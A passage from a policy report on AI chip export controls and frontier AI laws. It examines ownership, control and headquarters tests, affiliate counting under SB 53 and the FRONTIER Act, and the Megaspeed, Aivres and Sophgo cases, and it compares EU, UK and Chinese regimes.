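BIS responds that exporters should already be tracing ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions. This is fair for a large company with a sanctions team, because the search for shareholders is largely the same. The seller then has to check those shareholders against more lists and combine stakes across them, which the Treasury doesn't always require. A small manufacturer may have to buy access to a commercial database, and no database will help much if the customer is a private company in a country that doesn't make its share register public.

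The duty to resolve unknown stakes also puts careful sellers at a disadvantage. A seller that searches hard and finds a listed shareholder with a stake of unknown size must stop and probably apply for a licence. A less careful seller that misses the shareholder will ship, and although it is still liable if the stake turns out to be 50 percent, it may never find out.

The headquarters test is usually easier to apply, because the seller only has to trace one line of parents to the top of the group and can ignore small shareholders whose stakes might add up to 50 percent. The remote access rule removes some of this advantage, because the expected customer checks cover control as well as headquarters.

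A general control test would be the hardest for an exporter to apply. A shareholder agreement that gives Hanlu a veto over the budget would usually be private, and a server seller has no power to demand a copy. Even with a copy, its staff would need a lawyer to decide whether the veto amounted to control. This is the best argument for a 50 percent line, even though that line would leave out firms like the second Portuguese one.

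### Adding up a group's money

California's SB 53 uses a control test, defining a developer's affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it, directly or through intermediaries. This covers the developer's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, while BIS's Affiliates Rule extends only from a listed owner down to the companies it owns. Hanlu and the Portuguese firm it runs with a 49 percent stake would be affiliates under SB 53 but not under the Affiliates Rule.

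A control test is more practical for developers than for chip sellers because a developer applies it to itself. The developer knows who appoints its directors and what its contracts allow, and the state can demand the documents. A chip seller would have to get those documents from its customer.

BIS also counts affiliates for a different reason, which is that controlled goods might pass between them, while SB 53 counts them so that a large developer can't appear small. Suppose Corvane, the invented leading laboratory with $30 billion in annual revenue, moved its researchers into a new company that trained the models and sold nothing. The new company would have no revenue of its own, so without the affiliate clause it would be an ordinary frontier developer. Because the clause counts the whole group's $30 billion, the company would still be a large one.

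The FRONTIER Act adds up affiliates' AI spending as well as their revenue. A company can easily divide its spending among subsidiaries. Corvane, for example, could split its $25 billion annual AI budget equally among 100 subsidiaries, each of which would spend $750 million over three years. Unless the law added their spending together, none would reach the bill's $1 billion threshold for a large developer.

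Counting affiliates' revenue can produce strange results. Larkspur, the laboratory with a leading model and no revenue, is not a large developer in California. If a hotel chain with $3 billion in annual revenue bought 60 percent of it, Larkspur would become one, though its model and security would not have changed. It would also become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because it already meets the spending test and the chain's revenue would meet the revenue test. The same would happen if an investment fund controlled both companies.

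SB 53's revenue test matters only after a firm has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and any firm that can pay for that can pay for a safety framework. The usual objection to such a clause, that it burdens a small firm whose rich affiliate may not help it, is therefore weak against SB 53. A bigger problem is that SB 53 doesn't define "control", so a developer with $300 million in revenue can't be sure of its status if a cloud company owns 35 percent of it and can veto new models. The legislature could remove the doubt by stating which vetoes count as control.

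SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly add up their computing power. One company could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and pass it to a sister company, which would use another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company would have crossed the threshold itself. A court might treat the two as one developer, especially if they had divided the work to avoid the law. If the law counted affiliates' computing power together, a court wouldn't have to decide this.

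### Foreign investors and secret work

The United States already applies a control test to companies that do classified work. In its National Industrial Security Program, a contractor is under "foreign ownership, control or influence" if a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. This power counts even if the foreign interest never uses it.

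The contractor fills in a form about its foreign ties. It must report foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more, foreign board members, and various foreign debts, contracts and sources of income. Officials then decide what protection is necessary. If Larkspur wanted a secret contract and a friendly country's state investment fund owned part of it, the usual arrangements would be roughly these:

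- If the fund has no right to a board seat, Larkspur's board passes a resolution that keeps it away from classified information.
- If the fund can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, a security control agreement limits its role and adds a cleared American director from outside.
- If the fund controls the company, a special security agreement lets it keep some say in the business under tighter limits. Under a proxy agreement, cleared Americans would exercise nearly all of its votes instead.

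This approach would suit AI developers in some ways. A fund with a 20 percent stake and a veto over research plans could learn a lot about a model, but the 50 percent test would not cover it. Officials can adjust the arrangement to the investor's actual powers, which lets a laboratory keep foreign money while limiting the investor's access to model weights and training methods. The 5 percent reporting threshold is low, but it does less harm here than it would in an export rule because the company knows its own shareholders and an official reviews the answers.

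But the rules apply only to companies that seek classified work, so Congress would need to pass a law to extend them to every developer with dangerous models. It should not copy the whole system, because access to classified information is generally limited to cleared American citizens. Leading AI laboratories employ many foreigners, as Anthropic's trouble with the June 2026 order showed, and a laboratory that kept all of them away from the weights could lose some of its best researchers. A narrower law could require developers to disclose foreign stakes and limit what investors can see, and leave staff vetting to a separate security rule.

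Such limits would not stop a spy who owns no shares. They are also probably too slow for a company that raises money several times a year, unless officials can approve passive investors quickly.

### What "headquartered" means

BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". This causes no difficulty for most companies, but a company can register in one country, keep its official head office in a second and make its decisions in a third. Alibaba, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou. If the place of registration determined where a company is headquartered, the test would miss some of the largest Chinese technology companies.

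American courts face a similar question when they decide which state a company belongs to for certain lawsuits. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court chose the "nerve center", the place where senior managers direct and coordinate the business. It added that courts should disregard a headquarters that is only a mailbox or a bare office. BIS does not have to use this definition, but the definition fits the purpose of the export rule better than a registered address does.

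Suppose Wenmo, an invented AI start-up in Shenzhen, sets up a holding company in Singapore to own the whole business. Its chief executive and finance staff move there, while 300 engineers stay in Shenzhen. The ultimate parent is now formally Singaporean. If the chief executive runs the company from Singapore, its headquarters is also there under the nerve-centre test. If she flies in for board meetings and the founders still make the decisions in Shenzhen, the headquarters is still in Shenzhen. Moving to Hong Kong instead would make no difference, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

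Even a genuine move to Singapore may not change the security risk, because the engineers are still in Shenzhen. The remote access rule partly deals with this. Wenmo's Shenzhen subsidiary is itself headquartered in China, so a data centre in Germany would still need a licence to give the subsidiary's engineers access to more than 12 million TPP. The case is less clear if the Singaporean parent rents the chips, runs the training jobs in its own name and takes instructions from Shenzhen by email. The access could still be "for" the subsidiary, but the data centre's operator would have trouble detecting that.

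Companies in Malaysia and the other four high-risk countries also have a reason to put themselves under an American parent, because doing so would exempt their chip suppliers from the location-based licence requirement. A Malaysian data centre owner could put a Delaware company at the top of its group and claim the exemption. Under a nerve-centre test, the claim would fail unless the managers also moved to the United States.

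BIS could settle many of these cases by listing the factors it will consider, such as where the chief executive works, where the board meets and where most of the research staff are. It could also presume that a company that left a D:5 country within the past two years is still headquartered there unless the company shows otherwise. The company can produce that evidence much more easily than a chip seller can.

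## How have firms escaped coverage?

Restricted parties have mostly got around the chip rules by buying through an unlisted company or by renting chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Some of this was legal because the rules, as written, didn't apply to the deal. Sending controlled goods without the required licence is smuggling, and it often involves fraud, such as lying to the seller about who will use them. Legal avoidance and smuggling can look the same from outside, for example when servers are shipped to Malaysia. In the largest known case, involving the Singaporean data centre company Megaspeed, the authorities have yet to say which it was.

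### Megaspeed

On paper, Megaspeed became Singaporean during 2023. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* traces its history through company records. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, which The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* describes as a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. In March 2023 it took its present name and passed to Huang Le Limited. Its new managing director was Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. That November a newly formed company, Swiftdata, acquired all the shares. Huang left the board, and Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is now the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

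American investigators interviewed Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, after she had left its board, and the company says she left altogether that August. It is less clear who ultimately owns Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found a web of owners who may have ties to China.

Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, by Bloomberg's count. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, puts the number of chips at 136,000. Exporters generally needed no licence to send such chips to a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent, so the purchases were not illegal in themselves.

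Some of the chips are suspected to have gone on to China. Trade records showed more hardware arriving than Megaspeed appeared to have installed, according to Crypto News Navigator. Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter summarising a newspaper investigation, which described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. The boxed chips could have been awaiting a buyer in China, but they could also have been awaiting installation.

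Other evidence points to firms renting computing power abroad. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* carries a Reuters report on internal records of 110 contract approvals. Some of the largest deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, which was part of an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China. The records don't show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power.

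Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that Reuters also examined Chinese loan records, which showed that companies linked to Huang had financed up to 764 AI servers and modules in China, worth $270 million. The records don't establish that this equipment contained banned chips, or how it entered the country.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry, Nvidia and others had inspected it and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had received no evidence that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main Malaysian subsidiary, had broken Malaysian law, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*.

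### Two investigations and a late listing

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes its American timeline from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Lau and colleagues date this to late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the Commerce agents. They also report that a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

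In February 2025, Singapore police began their own investigation into whether servers that companies had declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence* (2026) reports that the police needed records from Supermicro, an American server maker, but received only "limited cooperation", and that repeated requests to US authorities produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that downplayed her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

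BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia banned the company. It also listed Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, along with Apex, Megaspeed (Thailand) and three companies in Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion happened.

The delay seems to have had little to do with the definition of a restricted party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that Commerce controlled the decision, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, notes that BIS had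 added nobody to the list since October 2025. The administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The 50 percent ownership test would not have covered Megaspeed either, because no known owner was on a list. The headquarters test might have covered it. Cotton's letter says that Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China and that Tan lived in Shanghai. If that is true, and if a company's headquarters is where its managers run it, Megaspeed was arguably a Chinese company all along and its suppliers needed licences for the chips. But the suppliers would have had to find this out for themselves, and BIS has never said what "headquartered" means.

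Two of the listed companies dispute their links to the case. MSFusion says it has no equity relationship with Megaspeed and no outsider controls it, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian firm MSFusion, on US trade blacklist, denies equity links*. But in stock exchange filings, a property developer that sold MSFusion land called it a Megaspeed subsidiary. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex had provided financing through Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. Alibaba says Apex never diverted controlled chips and plans to challenge the listing. An ownership test ignores loans, so BIS could connect Apex to Speedmatrix only by naming Apex.

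The day after the listing, DayOne, which rents data centre space to Megaspeed's unit Speedmatrix, began contacting its lenders, and it is now ending the contracts (Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*). Lawyers and officials still disagree about the listing's legal scope. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, notes that the entry lacks the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods. BIS replies that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

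### Inspur's company in California

Many of Megaspeed's chips came from an American subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that was already on the Entity List. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found in trade records that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly through this subsidiary.

The United States listed Inspur in 2023. Its Californian business then renamed itself Aivres and kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. In March 2025 BIS added several more Inspur subsidiaries by name, but not Aivres. Asia Times reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion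 of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also reports that the New York Times traced the computers' use to Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

The gap is in the law, since Aivres's ownership was not secret. Aivres is legally separate from its listed parent, and even the suspended Affiliates Rule leaves out American companies, as The National Law Review (2026) notes. When a supplier delivers chips to Aivres in California, nothing leaves the country, so there is no export to license. When Aivres ships the finished servers to Malaysia, the rules apply to who receives them, not to who owns the sender, so whether a particular shipment was illegal depends on the recipient and on what Aivres knew about it.

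Since November 2026, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia have needed a licence, so BIS should now know about them in advance. BIS could go further without a new law by sending Aivres an "is informed" letter, a tool it has used on Anthropic, to require a licence for all of Aivres's exports of advanced servers.

### Sophgo's order at TSMC

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and can't freely order advanced chips from TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not on the list, so it could. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chip matched one Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

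In January 2025 BIS listed Sophgo and related companies, including two in Singapore, for supporting China's development of advanced chips and because they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not accuse Sophgo in the listing of having passed the chips on, and no public document shows how they got from Sophgo to Huawei. By Thompson Hine's count, the listing covers 16 companies. They now need a licence for everything under US export rules and can expect BIS to refuse it.

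The control failed because it depended on what the foundry knew. TSMC needed a licence only if it knew, or should have known, what the chip was and where it was going, and its customer supplied most of that information. BIS responded with the foundry rule, which took effect on the same day as Sophgo's listing and requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is controlled until someone shows otherwise. The rule is a better response than the listing because another designer can replace Sophgo within months, and TechInsights could find the chip only after Huawei had it.

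### Renting in practice

Chinese developers have also used advanced chips abroad without buying them. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models in local data centres with Nvidia chips. In a letter of 15 November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). According to Reuters, Apex alone paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

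Before the remote access rule, most people in the industry thought suppliers could lawfully supply a data centre mainly serving one Chinese company without a licence. BIS claims that they always needed one. If a court agreed, some of the best-known examples of lawful avoidance would turn out to have been violations.

### Smuggling and fraud

In smuggling cases, the rules usually cover the deal, but the deal is hard to detect. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that two of them allegedly assured a server supplier that the goods would go only to the authorised end user. The third allegedly named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. The servers went to Malaysia, and the minister in charge said Singapore didn't know whether they had stayed there.

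In 2026, American prosecutors alleged a larger scheme in which a co-founder of Supermicro worked with a Southeast Asian company and a "rotating cast" of brokers to divert servers, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. They have not identified any of the 17 as a Megaspeed defendant.

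Estimates of how many restricted chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It calls this almost certainly an underestimate, because it used only six months of government records and counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly. Cotton's letter cites a Financial Times estimate of $1 billion in sales to China within three months of 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the think tank had to judge how much smuggling never becomes public.

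Megaspeed's imports cost about $33,800 per chip ($4.6 billion ÷ 136,000), including the rest of the server, which gives a rough way to compare these figures. At that price, C4ADS's findings amount to about 400 chips, while $1 billion would buy about 30,000, or 118,000 a year if sales continued at the same pace. The annual figure is close to the think tank's middle estimate, but the two cover different years, and smuggled chips probably cost more. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. Developers could therefore do four such runs at once with 140,000 similar chips if they held all of them, but smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers.

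### Developers

There are few documented cases of AI developers restructuring to escape a frontier AI law. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and its duties are light enough that few firms would reorganise to avoid them. Firms would have more reason to reorganise if the law required a licence.

**Related firms could escape coverage by splitting the training between them.** SB 53 doesn't expressly require adding up affiliates' computing power, and the FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about whether to count training that another company has done on the same model.

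**A company with little revenue could hold the model.** The affiliate clauses in both measures address this if the same owner controls the company and its higher-revenue affiliates. They may not work if the holder is formally independent, such as a foundation that licenses its only model to one large firm. That firm could depend on the model, pay for its upkeep and influence its release without clearly controlling the foundation.

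**A developer could sell the weights.** California defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so a buyer that only runs it may have no duties, even to protect the weights. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 sensibly made a buyer that acquired full rights to a model take on the developer's duties. Sales abroad are a further problem because BIS has repealed its general control on model weights. The government can still review a foreign purchase of an American developer, block sales to listed companies or send an "is informed" letter, but it must first learn of the sale.

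**A head office could move abroad.** Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A company can have good commercial reasons to move. A compute threshold would probably not have covered Manus anyway, because it built its product largely on other companies' models. Moving would not take a developer outside SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because both can cover foreign developers. A move matters more for restricted parties, whose status can depend on where their parent company is headquartered.

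### Which remedies would have helped?

A beneficial ownership register records the people who ultimately own or control a company. Singapore's ordinary company records were already enough for reporters to trace Megaspeed's owners and discover that an interior design firm occupied Swiftdata's registered address, which a careful seller could also have noticed. But a register depends on what companies declare, and the police concluded that Huang had given them inaccurate information about her role. A register also would not have helped with Aivres, whose Chinese parent was already publicly known.

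Location checks would have helped more with the question that the Singapore police couldn't answer. A chip can send a signed reply to a trusted server, and the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore this quickly can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow, and a boxed chip can't reply. The check also doesn't show who is renting the chip. Nvidia has begun to require location checks from some overseas cloud providers, and the Chip Security Act would require them for advanced chips generally.

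Sellers are liable if they ignore signs that a buyer will break the rules, but the government seldom penalises them unless the buyer is on a list. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that six of the year's first seven export enforcement actions stemmed from Entity List violations. It also warns that buying networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant companies. Together, these findings suggest that when BIS stops adding names, it also weakens enforcement against sellers.

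Nvidia voluntarily banned Megaspeed 17 months before the government listed it, but McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, and he has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. The law could require a seller that cuts off a customer over diversion concerns to tell BIS and apply the ban to the customer's whole group. Lenders can also add pressure. American banks tightened the terms of their loans after Bridge Data Centres, another landlord, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February 2026.

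The broadest remedy is a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a rule. US export regulations already forbid transactions intended to evade them, but that ban didn't help with overseas renting while most people thought no rule applied to it. Tax law offers more experience with such clauses. Britain has had a general anti-abuse rule since 2013, and an independent panel gives opinions on whether an arrangement was reasonable. Those opinions give taxpayers some idea of the limits.

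A similar clause would suit AI developers, because the regulator can demand the board papers that explain why a company split its training or moved a model. It would suit chip sellers much less well, because a salesperson in Texas can check a customer's name and perhaps its owners, but can't be expected to know why the customer set up a subsidiary in Johor.

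## How do other governments draw the line?

The European Union, like the American states, covers AI developers mainly by the number of computing operations used to train their models, but its officials can also cover developers below the threshold or exempt those above it. Britain lists sensitive sectors and requires buyers to report deals in them. China relies much more on official discretion. In 2025 the Netherlands used an emergency law to take powers over a single chip maker. Some firms fall under several of these systems and receive contradictory orders.

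### The European Union's presumption

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. A provider is, roughly, a firm that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the firm is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

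The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider must test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act has no revenue or spending test, so Larkspur, the invented laboratory with a leading model and no sales, would have the same duties as Google.

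A provider can try to rebut the presumption:

1. It adds up the operations used to train the model, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25, or of learning that it will.
3. It can attach evidence that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts the evidence or rejects it. If it rejects the evidence, the heavier duties apply.

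According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the provider has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Harbottle, the invented supermarket chain whose large model performs like the best of two years ago, would have a good case. California would not let it make that case. The Commission has broad leeway in deciding which models count as the most advanced, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, so closer cases are hard to predict.

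The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. It presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model. The model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

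This power could cover Tarn, the open-weight developer whose model took only 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but the case would not be easy. The law requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Tarn is nearly a year behind. The Commission might have to rely on the model's reach, which is hard to measure because people who download open weights don't have to register with anyone.

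The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, up or down, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Maldonado points out that the Act expressly directs the Commission to consider better algorithms and hardware. The American FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

### The one-third guideline

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it changes the model significantly. The Commission normally assumes a change is significant when it takes more than a third of the original training compute. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25. Pellworth, the tax software firm, used 10^23 operations for its fine-tuning, which is far below that threshold.

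Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* describes a fallback threshold for anyone who modifies a model but doesn't know its original training compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. In the example above, the fallback would lower the threshold from 6.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. If a developer keeps its compute secret, customers who modify its model can therefore become providers at a twentieth of the normal level.

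A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

The guideline doesn't deal well with a firm that removes a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little computing. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure almost as a fixed rule. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, calls it an "indicative criterion", which would leave officials free to act below it. Orrick's reading fits the underlying test better, since that test is based on changes in capability and risk.

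A developer can't use the guideline to restart its own count of training compute, because the Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Two related companies might be able to, however. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and its sister company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The finished model has used 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk line, but the sister has added only 31 percent of the original compute and so is not normally a provider. This gap exists only when the first model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and the Commission could close it by treating the two companies as one provider.

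### Cloud firms, and what Brussels leaves alone

The EU covers cloud providers and data centre owners through NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that each member state must write into its own law. NIS2 puts both in its "digital infrastructure" sector and generally covers firms with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. These firms must manage their cyber risks and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

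Merrow, the invented German operator with 20,000 H100s, would be covered even if it had only 30 staff, because the chips alone are worth hundreds of millions of euros. The test does not depend on what the chips can do or who rents them. The directive's definition of a data centre service also excludes in-house data centres, so a developer that trains only its own models on its own servers may have no NIS2 duties as a data centre.

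Neither NIS2 nor the AI Act is a national security law in the strict sense. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can fine a developer for poor model security, but member states decide whether to license exports of chipmaking machines or let a foreign buyer take over a chip plant.

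### Britain's list of sectors

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, regulates buyers. Anyone seeking to acquire more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a firm working in one of 17 sensitive areas must notify the government and wait for approval. The duty applies again if the stake passes 50 or 75 percent. It also applies to British buyers, so nobody has to decide where a buyer is really headquartered. A notifiable deal completed without approval is void.

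Three of the 17 areas matter most here:

- The **artificial intelligence** definition covers firms that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.
- **Computing hardware** covers firms that own processor designs and firms that make or package processors and memory chips.
- **Data infrastructure** mainly covers facilities that handle data for specified public authorities or exchange traffic between public communications networks.

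These definitions depend on purpose, not scale. A ten-person firm that makes face-recognition software is covered, but a laboratory with an excellent general-purpose model is covered only if its work serves one of the three purposes. Most leading laboratories now work on cyber security, so they would probably be covered. A data centre that stores records for a ministry can be covered, while a much larger one full of AI chips is not covered if all its customers are private.

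The UK government announced in March 2026 that it would revise its national security investment rules (*Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*). The revision will narrow the AI definition so that fewer low-risk deals have to be reported, and will make semiconductors a separate sector (Hill Dickinson, *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act*). The effect on paperwork may be small, because the government's estimate, cited by Taylor Wessing (2026), ranged from about 35 more notifications a year to about 10 fewer. The new definitions need secondary legislation, which Skadden expected later in 2026 (*UK Proposes Updates to Scope of National Security and Investment Act Regime*). The 2021 definitions apply until that legislation takes effect.

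Ministers can also examine a deal that nobody had to report. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, to sell at least 86 percent of a chip plant in Newport, Wales. Nexperia had taken full control of the plant in 2021, before the Act came into force.

### Counting megawatts

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *UK Cyber Security Bill*, a guide by the security vendor Kiteworks. This status brings government support in a crisis but no legal duties, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add. The bill's threshold is 1 megawatt of "rated IT load", the power supplied to computing equipment in normal operation, according to a UK government factsheet. Operators above it would have to register with the communications regulator Ofcom, take security measures and report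 significant incidents. The threshold is 10 megawatts for a site that serves only its owner's IT needs.

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can run about 98 servers, or 784 chips. By coincidence, that is close to the 758 chips at which the American remote access rule begins. But a megawatt of ordinary web servers counts the same as a megawatt of AI chips. This is reasonable for a law meant to keep services running, but it would be a poor way to control AI training, particularly as newer chips perform more operations per watt.

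The higher threshold for a company's own site could exempt an AI developer with 7,000 H100s. It is less clear whether the developer would still be exempt if it also used them to answer paying customers' questions, since that work is arguably not part of its own IT needs. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that the rules would apply to foreign operators that provide the service in Britain. It also reports that Microsoft wants an exemption for data centres that only support a cloud service, because the same operation could otherwise be regulated twice.

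The UK's cyber security bill has been in the House of Lords since June 2026, and the government proposed another amendment, on AI-related cyber incidents, on 19 October (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The duties on data centres need further regulations, so they will not begin when the bill becomes law. Baker McKenzie expects the law to be in full effect by 2028 (*UK Cyber Security Bill*, 2026).

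### China's unpublished list

China regulates "critical information infrastructure", which includes networks whose failure could seriously harm national security or the economy, in telecommunications, energy, finance, transport and other sectors. Under regulations in force since September 2021, each sector's regulator writes its own criteria, decides which operators are covered and notifies them. The government doesn't publish a full list. A cloud company that serves banks might be on it, but its foreign suppliers may have no way to find out.

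An operator on the list must store personal and important data collected in China inside the country. If it buys technology that could affect national security, it must also request a cybersecurity review. An internet platform with personal data on more than a million users must pass the same review before listing its shares abroad, so a popular Chinese chatbot company would need one before selling shares in New York.

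Governments can use cybersecurity reviews to restrict a foreign chip maker's sales without banning it. In May 2023 the Chinese authorities announced that products from Micron, the American memory maker, had failed a review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The order applied to the operators and restricted Micron's sales to them, but Micron could still sell to everyone else.

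China also has an ownership test that resembles the American Affiliates Rule. On 9 October 2025, ten days after that rule appeared, the Commerce Ministry announced new controls on rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment depends on. The ministry said it would in principle refuse licences for exports to foreign companies on its control and watch lists, and to subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by those companies. It would also review, case by case, exports of rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or to develop AI with potential military uses.

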